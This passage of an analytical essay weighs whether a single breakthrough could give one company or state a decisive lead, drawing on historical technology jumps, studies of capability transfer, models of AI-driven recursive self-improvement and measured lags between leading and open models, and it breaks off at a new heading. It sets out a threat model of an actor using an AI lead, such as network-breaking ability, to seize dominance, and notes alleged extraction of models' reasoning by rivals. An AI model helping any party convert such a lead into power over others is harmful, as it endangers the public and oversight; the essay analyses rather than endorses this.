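Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives doubled twice, from about half that of the same weight of TNT to about twice that. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had about 4,500 times the power of its weight in TNT, which added about eleven doublings at once. At the earlier rate, that much progress would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. Other ways of fitting the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

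The size of the jump from conventional to nuclear explosives comes from physics. Grace (2015) points out in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear reactions typically involve about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical reactions, with nothing in between. No series of small improvements to TNT could have produced a jump that large. Byrnes's undiscovered learning algorithm would be similar if nothing useful lies between it and today's language models.

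The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, also needed an enormous investment of around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. By the time anyone understood that such a weapon was possible, a huge effort to build one was already worthwhile.

AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons at first delivered more explosive power per dollar than earlier explosives. One early bomb cost about $335 million to make, in 2014 dollars, and was as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT. That is about $16,800 per ton, or about $111,000 if the development costs are spread over the first nine bombs. In 1920, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500, and an equally powerful amount of ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. This rough comparison favours the older explosives because their prices leave out the rest of the bomb. A more recent American plan for 3,000 weapons works out at about $400 per ton.

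Explosive power per kilogram still explains better than price why the bomb mattered in war, because one aircraft could carry the bomb but none could carry 20,000 tons of TNT. Someone blasting a tunnel would have cared much more about price. The bomb was no improvement for that purpose, even though it was thousands of years ahead of the trend for use in war.

The superconductor is a better example of a pure insight, since it contradicted the accepted theory and didn't need a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Physicists had taken a theory from 1957 to mean that nothing could superconduct above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller found a ceramic that did. By AI Impacts' measure, their discovery was a jump of only 26 years of progress, and Grace doesn't count it as robust. The 140-year jump came a year later, from a related material.

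Other discoveries followed quickly, and the record rose to about 125 kelvin by 1988, but then progress nearly stopped. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the record for materials that don't need high pressure stood for more than 30 years. Sabine's Newsletter reports that researchers in Texas have since raised it from 133 to 151 kelvin, or −122°C.

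Nobody gained power over others from these discoveries. The materials still need a lot of cooling, and the first discovery soon led to many similar ones, so no single owner had an advantage to exploit. Even a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, on a measure scientists care about, can be of little use to someone seeking dominance.

### How common such jumps are

About 32% of the trends that AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in a given year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. Grace concluded that jumps are more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

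AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then chose metrics partly because those metrics seemed likely to contain a jump.

A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The author read briefly about each and decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps, equal to 24% of the technologies, seemed big. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, about 4 of the 50, or 8%, would have had a large and robust jump.

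The author also estimated that, leaving out printing, the average wait for a big jump was 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at some point. Since only about a tenth of technologies have a large and robust jump, the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year.

This matches AI Impacts' figure, but that may be a coincidence, because the survey relied on one person's quick judgements. Somebody from AI Impacts commented that the two projects had eight technologies in common. The survey listed seven of these as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts had confirmed only three. The commenter added that broad categories such as robotics contain many technologies, so a jump in one is little evidence of jumps in the rest. The author checked whether breadth mattered and found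 big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones.

AI Impacts may also have missed some real jumps, because it counted a jump as robust only if good data existed. Grace, the survey's author, was surprised that the fall in book prices after the invention of printing didn't qualify. She explains that prices had apparently fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment, so the second fall didn't stand out.

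Even a rate of 0.1% a year adds up if there are several dangerous domains. Suppose there are ten, each with that chance, and that they are independent. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one large jump is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

If only three in ten jumps come from a new idea or phenomenon, as in the table, the figure falls to about 6%. These figures are illustrative and cover only the first of the scenario's four steps. For AI in particular, the survey's author guessed a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, and called this adjustment unprincipled.

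### Before and after a breakthrough

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, looks at how inventions such as the laser, penicillin and the telegraph arrived. He leaves out many of the record-breaking ships and buildings because they mostly depended on somebody having the money and the desire to build them. He hasn't tested his patterns statistically, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

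The first version of a technology is almost always poor. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic cable took most of a day to send a short message and failed within weeks. The first equipment for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient. Korzekwa argues that first versions are poor because making something work at all is hard enough, so inventors put off making it practical.

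Improvement then tends to be rapid. Between 1800 and 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years. Doctors successfully used a laser in eye surgery within 18 months of its invention. Grace noticed a similar pattern across the whole collection. Of the fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a jump.

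A poor first version of a powerful AI method would give competitors and governments some warning, much as Greenblatt expects. But the warning might be short, and experts might disagree about what it meant. Korzekwa found that specialists often disagreed about whether a method would work until someone made it work. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail completely, and few of the people racing to build a laser believed in the design that won.

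Many famous breakthroughs also followed less famous ones. Doctors treated syphilis with a drug called the "magic bullet" before penicillin, and bright argon flashes came before the laser. Progress was often already so fast when the famous invention arrived that its jump above the trend was small or absent.

The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the pattern that first versions of a technology are poor. Its builders worked in secret, in a hurry and with extremely scarce materials, so they solved many of the practical problems before their first test. Korzekwa thinks a multi-billion-dollar state effort could likewise produce an AI system that is dangerous or strategically valuable in its first version.

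### Whether the history applies to AI

The number of jumps depends heavily on the choice of metric. The first telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend for a 140-character message, but a ship was faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words. The shape of the earlier trend matters too. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead, assuming ships had been growing exponentially. But the warships AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and extrapolating from that faster growth reduces the jump to between 11 and 13 years.

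Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it did its main job. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features. The six trends that tracked a product's overall performance averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference matters for the scenario because a leader would need an advantage in something useful, such as winning a cyber conflict, rather than in an isolated test score.

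The atomic bomb's jump was worth thousands of years of progress partly because explosives had improved so slowly. The bomb multiplied their power by about 2,250. If AI efficiency triples every year, the same factor equals about seven years of progress (ln 2,250 ÷ ln 3). A jump of a century, which AI Impacts would call large, would need a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so it is close to impossible in AI efficiency. Much smaller jumps could still matter, because a three-year lead might be enough for somebody to do a great deal of harm.

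A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argued that almost anything looks continuous to somebody who studies enough old records. A few specialists may have watched a number rise for years without knowing that it would matter. The commenter preferred to ask whether a change was abrupt for other large groups and their decision-making. For example, shipbuilding may have progressed gradually in Europe, but the change was abrupt for the Aztecs.

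The survey's author replied that the survey hadn't smoothed over any jumps in this way. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, but it improved so quickly that the author counted it as a jump. German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it. The author added that if the method did hide some jumps, the 24% would be too low.

The commenter is right that surprise depends on who is watching. Rival AI companies follow the technical measures closely, so a curve that looks smooth to them gives them a chance to keep up. Governments and the public mostly don't follow these measures, and could be unprepared for a change that every specialist had expected.

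Trends can also be the wrong evidence. In the 1930s, a physicist who compared the mass of uranium with the masses of the lighter elements it can split into would have learned far more about future bombs than someone who plotted the power of explosives since the Middle Ages. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes a similar choice in AI forecasting between extrapolating from what AI systems do now and reasoning from factors such as the human brain's abilities, the resources it uses and the training data available for each task.

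*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that a steady trend often predicts the next year or two of progress. But the trend leaves out the most important information, which is what level of progress would change the world. A company's system could improve at exactly the expected rate and still become the first that can break into nearly any network.

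Inventions may not be the right comparison. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* asks whether one should start from past technological revolutions or from the appearance of a new, smarter species. Ships and explosives have little bearing on the appearance of a new species, and there are too few known cases to calculate how often that leads to a sudden jump.

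## How an advantage in one domain can reach others

A company whose AI system is far ahead in one domain can extend that advantage to other domains in four ways. It can use the same method to build systems for them. Training the system on one kind of task may also make it better at others. The company can use its advantage to gain money, computing power or allies. And if the domain is AI research, progress can improve the company's systems in every other domain. A general learner of the kind Byrnes expects could teach itself any subject, so it would not need any of these.

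### Using the same method again

The best-known attempt to reuse an AI breakthrough began with the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing itself, without any human games. It used one neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. The program looked ahead from these suggestions and found better moves than the network would have chosen by itself. DeepMind trained the network to match those moves and to predict the game's result, and the program then played itself again. It reached a superhuman level after three days, as Yudkowsky noted in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017).

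Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same program to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). For the new version, AlphaZero, they removed two shortcuts that worked because a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. They also had the program estimate the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess games can end in a draw. Nearly all the other settings were the same for all three games.

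AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the champion shogi program, after less than two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. Training was this fast because 5,000 specialised chips generated practice games in parallel. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games used in the four hours of chess training.

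Silver and colleagues used the same method for each game, but they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero from scratch each time, so the copy that played Go couldn't play chess. The method also needs exact rules, so that a computer can simulate any number of games, and a clear result at the end of each one. Diplomacy and running an army have neither exact rules nor clear results.

DeepMind also tried to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem without these features. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had hoped for half a century to predict that shape from the chain. Rothman (2023) writes in *Starting at Go* that DeepMind started on this problem almost as soon as the team came home from the match against Lee Sedol. Its program, AlphaFold, couldn't learn by playing against itself. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that the first version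 instead learned from known protein structures to predict the distances between parts of the chain, then adjusted the shape to fit them.

At an international contest in 2018, AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of 43 test proteins, while the next-best method did so for 3. But its median error was 6.6 ångströms, and biologists needed an error of about 1 ångström, roughly the size of a hydrogen atom. After about six months of trying to improve the program, the team decided it would never be that accurate. They started again, and for another six months to a year their results got worse.

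In 2020, AlphaFold2 predicted protein structures with a median error of 0.96 ångströms. It had 32 component algorithms, and when its designers disabled parts of the system, they found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that several generations of biologists built and that now holds about 200,000 structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's own paper, attributes much of the field's earlier progress to the growth of this collection and of genome sequencing.

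DeepMind extended its advantage from Go to biology, but this took about four years and an almost entirely new system. Its work on Go had given it a team that knew how to build such systems and a reputation that attracted people. John Jumper, who had a background in protein physics and led the work on AlphaFold2, sent DeepMind his CV after hearing rumours that it was moving from Go to proteins. The advantage also didn't stay exclusive to DeepMind. Rothman recounts that a group at the University of Washington explored the main ideas DeepMind had described at the contest, built a program that came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy, and published it within days of DeepMind's paper.

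### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded from Go

AlphaGo Zero reopened the Foom Debate in 2017. Hanson had stressed the importance of accumulated knowledge and, as Yudkowsky remembered it, of special-purpose parts that many companies would build and sell to each other. AlphaGo Zero used no such parts and none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better without that knowledge. Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, took this as evidence that a simple design can matter more than accumulated knowledge, and that one laboratory can get far ahead of the rest. He also pointed out that Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any recursive self-improvement. He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI.

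Hanson replied that computer science had already produced many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most practical problems still require complicated combinations of such tools, so he doubted that finding another, even the last one needed, would let a single team outperform the rest of the world across the whole economy. He thought the complexity of systems with broad abilities, such as the human brain, would be better evidence than success at one game. He agreed that neither view was easy to refute.

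AlphaFold partly supports both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. Its team far outperformed all competitors, as Yudkowsky would expect, but needed dozens of components and decades of other people's measurements, which is closer to Hanson's view. Language models are also mixed evidence, because one fairly simple design handles translation, programming and mathematics, but only after training on an enormous amount of human writing.

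### Skills that transfer

A language model has many abilities, so training that improves one might improve others. Several recent experiments test this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, on mathematics alone. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives scores in per cent.

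| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

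Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all of these scores, though some only slightly. Training by imitation improved the model's mathematics nearly as much but damaged several other abilities. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 models from other developers. Most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved in other areas, but those trained by reinforcement learning again did better.

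*Breaking Barriers* (2025) found much less transfer, even with reinforcement learning. None of the models trained on a single domain made statistically significant gains outside that domain. One existing model improved by 30% in the domain it was trained on but got 23% worse in unfamiliar ones.

The kind of task may explain part of this disagreement. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the scoring method. Reinforcement learning on competition mathematics raised the score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training contained almost no programming. It improved open-ended conversation less than training on conversations did. On a test in which another AI model compares pairs of responses, the copy trained on mathematics won 29.9% of the time, up from 4.3%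 before training, while a copy trained on conversations won 61.2%. Training on conversations also improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

Most of the gains in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 prompts. Yin and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to better reasoning, since formatting mistakes explain very little of the change. Still, so little practice probably brought out abilities the model had already learned in earlier training. If so, transfer could help a model make full use of what it knows about a domain, but might not take it far ahead of rivals there.

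Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models were trained to choose the best of several answers. Training on mathematics also helped them choose between programs, but training on programs did little for their choices in mathematics. One suggested reason is that automatic tests of a program miss some errors and reject some good solutions, which makes the feedback less reliable.

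*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, improved on six outside programming tests after reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks. Its score on one set of difficult command-line tasks rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On a test that requires building complete software systems and can take hours, it finished 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. The researchers ran each test only once, and their employer, Surge AI, sells training data.

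Mehta and colleagues also compared the model's attempts before and after training. The original model often completed most of a task but missed a requirement or broke something that had been working. The trained model was better at checking and finishing its work. Those skills could help with long tasks in many domains, although all six tests were about coding. In an earlier study by the same group, training on office work raised a model's score on a programming test from 20.5% to 26.3%.

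A company with a large lead in programming or hacking could therefore expect some improvement in mathematics, science and other fields where a computer can check the answers. There is much less evidence that the lead would extend to persuasion or politics. None of these experiments started with a system far ahead of its rivals, so they can't show how much of a very large lead would transfer.

### Money, computing power and allies

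Even a skill that doesn't transfer to other domains may earn money. A system that could predict share prices would make money for its owner immediately, whereas one that could prove theorems might earn very little. To gain an advantage in other domains, the owner would then have to spend the money on something useful there, such as chips, data or skilled staff.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI raises a company's income, the income pays for computing power and data, and these make the AI better. The loop already operates within AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. Outside investors still provide most of the money these companies spend, so a convincing demonstration of a system's abilities could bring in funds before the system had earned anything.

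But this takes time. Data centres need land, electricity and permission, and in the first three months of 2026 local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects. A difference in growth rates also takes years to produce a large difference in size. If the leader and a rival start with equal revenue, and the leader's triples every year while the rival's doubles, the leader's will be ten times as large after 5.7 years.

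Selling access also lets rivals study the system and train their own models on its outputs. Customers may not benefit quickly enough to pay much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Allies can provide things that a company can't easily buy. A government could give it legal permission, electricity and protection from sabotage. But if the government took over the project, as Bostrom thought it might, the state rather than the company would extend the advantage.

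### When the domain is AI research

A company whose breakthrough is in AI research can improve its systems without selling anything. How far this takes it depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Economists model the process like this:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^l

Here A is how much the software can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and R is research effort. The exponent l measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves. The ratio r = l ÷ b is the return to research. When A and R are both growing steadily, A doubles r times each time R doubles.

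Now suppose AI systems take over all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A. Setting R = A gives

dA/dt = A^(1 + b(r − 1))

Each doubling then takes 2^(b(1 − r)) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take when b is 1.

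| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, in multiples of the first | Ten doublings if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 | 7.6 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 | 1.4 years |

In this model, Good's intelligence explosion happens only if r is above 1. But a company could gain a dangerous lead without an explosion. Even at r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes three months, the first three doublings take only 11 months in total and produce an eightfold improvement.

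The model holds the number of chips fixed, but companies keep buying more. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. For example, developers often have to train a new AI model before they can benefit from a better algorithm. Because of such delays, the doublings can't keep getting shorter forever.

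### How strong the feedback is now

R = A is a strong assumption, because people still do much of the research, and experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with a rough estimate of how much improvements in models have actually helped research. They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each grown about threefold a year.

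The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by putting results from many tests on one scale. By one estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, that gain would have to roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic staff have since estimated in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on its own, though it appears to be getting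 stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 1, engineers would have needed to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and a 3.2-fold gain would be enough. The figure from Anthropic's staff would exceed that, but a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

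Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would make r smaller. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Comparisons with human researchers give mixed results. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with people's, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Recent models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make software or training code more efficient. But they often fail at complicated debugging, and one review of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

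Forecasts differ too. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

### Where gains in AI research could stop

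AI systems may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts" that end when the slower part limits progress. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

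New algorithms may need more computing power before they are of much use, as the transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the available computing power caps the gains from better algorithms. An AI system could then discover years' worth of better algorithms in a week, but its owner would have to wait for more chips to benefit from most of them. Researchers who tried to measure how well extra labour can substitute for computing power in experiments got inconclusive results.

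Better AI research may also fail to improve every domain. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A company could then have systems that are extraordinarily good at making algorithms more efficient but only slightly better at persuasion or military planning. They add that the systems might discover a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use, which would quickly broaden the advantage. That algorithm would closely resemble the one Byrnes expects, except that AI systems would have found it.

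## How long rivals take to catch up

A company with a breakthrough can use it to dominate others only if it finishes before a rival has something as good. If U is the time the company needs to turn its advantage into lasting power, and L is the length of its lead, the condition is

U < L

Rivals have to notice that something is possible, work out how to do it, and then build their own version, so

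L = time to notice + time to work it out + time to build

The imaginary company that learned to break into almost any network had an eighteen-month lead, which was enough to take control. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a rival that understood a new method the moment it appeared would have to train a model, which might take three months. Secrecy can lengthen the lead by making the method harder to notice and work out.

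### How ideas get out

Diffusion is the spread of an idea or ability from the leader to others. Publication is the fastest route and the easiest to close, because a company can stop publishing. A company that keeps its own ideas secret still benefits from other people's, since large AI companies follow the academic literature and study their competitors' open models.

Staff who change jobs take what they know with them, and secrecy can only limit how many people know the important parts. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but higher pay tends to draw them to richer companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A richer competitor could therefore get a small company's breakthrough by hiring a few of its employees.

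Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. According to Fast Company Middle East, someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its reasoning methods. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of one DeepSeek model's reasoning ability to smaller models.

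Copies trained on a leading model's outputs are usually worse than the original. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that this kind of training cuts the computing power a rival needs severalfold for a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow range. That is a problem for a company whose whole advantage lies in one domain. It can prevent this copying by refusing to sell access, but it then gives up the income.

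Theft is harder to prevent, and secrecy makes an idea more worth stealing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. His account is second-hand and the experts are unnamed, but they are responsible for keeping the companies' secrets.

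A thief may need less to steal an idea than to steal and run a finished model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts one version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about 1.56 terabytes, and a recommended setup for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. An idea may fit on a few pages or in somebody's memory. If the core of intelligence is as simple as Byrnes thinks, it would be among the easiest valuable secrets to carry out of a building.

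### Independent discovery

Even with perfect security, a rival can make the same discovery independently. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, because discoveries become possible when the necessary groundwork exists, and many researchers have access to it. He also thought that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had several if the others hadn't stopped work when they heard the news. Rivals who don't know about a secret discovery have no such reason to stop.

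Two famous cases show how long an unpublished idea can stay exclusive. Newton worked out the calculus in the 1660s and published little about it, and Leibniz found it independently about ten years later. Darwin had the idea of natural selection in 1838, and Wallace reached it twenty years after that. But few people were working on either problem. The expected wait for a second discovery falls as the number of competent groups rises:

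expected wait = 1 ÷ (number of groups × each group's chance per year)

If each group has a 5% chance a year, two groups would take about ten years on average and twenty groups about one year. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Secrecy keeps rivals from learning that a breakthrough is possible, which is valuable information. Once one company has shown that a method works, others put far more effort into reproducing it, an effect Epoch AI compares to the breaking of the four-minute mile. Academics nearly matched AlphaFold2 in only about seven months.

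### Measured lags

The most regular measurements compare the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, with the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better than it. The time between the two dates averaged four months. The average rises to six months under a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

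Others have since made similar estimates. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used METR's data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each major open model, on its release date, with the first closed model to score as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate lags for particular skills.

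| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, many tests | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, many tests | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
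| Open and closed models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Major open models and earlier closed models | May 2024 to December 2026 | About 2 to 6 months | HeadTopics |
| Chinese and American models, many tests | From 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The lag between the best companies is even shorter. GPT-4 had the highest score on the Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, including Claude 3 Opus, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, so some of these changes may be noise.

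The seven-week median also measures how long each model led, rather than each company. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and then o1, led for 96 and 98 days in a row. Together they kept OpenAI in first place for 194 days, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them in March 2025. That six-month lead is more relevant to the single-breakthrough scenario than the median is, because it followed an identifiable new idea.

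Most of the lags in the table also look backwards. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes between how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. A company planning to exploit its lead needs the second figure, which is harder to know because it depends on how fast the follower improves:

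time to catch up = gap in points ÷ follower's gain per year

In early 2026, open models trailed closed models by 8 points. If open models improved at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, they would need about seven months to reach the level closed models had then. At 6 points a year, they would need sixteen months.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released preliminary versions of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and when the model spent longer reasoning. It kept secret the details of the method, the training data and the model's size. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly because the full text would have helped competitors.

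DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and published both the model and an account of how it worked. The team started with an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and training rewarded those that scored above the group's average.

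An early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason in this way without any worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek reports that during training, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the competition that R1 was later tested on. DeepSeek had also tried two more complex methods, searching through many possible next steps and scoring each step separately, but neither worked well for it.

DeepSeek already had most of what it needed to build R1. It had published its technique for comparing attempts within a group in early 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. It also had a strong language model, DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. For the o1 estimate, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built the model from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little. It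 estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so about four-fifths of the computing power behind R1 was used to train V3, the model R1 was built from.

How completely DeepSeek caught up depends on the test. The average gap between open and closed models on Mozilla's set of tests was close to zero by February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Newer closed reasoning models then widened it to 3.3 percentage points. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, DeepSeek's R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but still fell short of the best closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they consider the open models of mid-2026 much closer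 to closed ones in practical use.

On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 scored 142.0 and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, a difference well within the margin of error. By that measure, DeepSeek, with far less computing power than OpenAI, matched the finished o1 about five months after its release and about eight months after OpenAI first showed the method.

Meanwhile, the idea helped the whole field. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models that don't reason in this way have gained only 6 points a year. This makes OpenAI's discovery one of the most valuable in the history of language models, but other companies had most of the benefit within a year.

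R1 is also evidence that a lead based on an idea is less secure than one based on computing power. Epoch AI doubts that copying, hiring and training on a rival's outputs can together make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. If a small company has the breakthrough, its larger competitors can copy the idea and run it on far more chips.

### Whether a short lead can be enough

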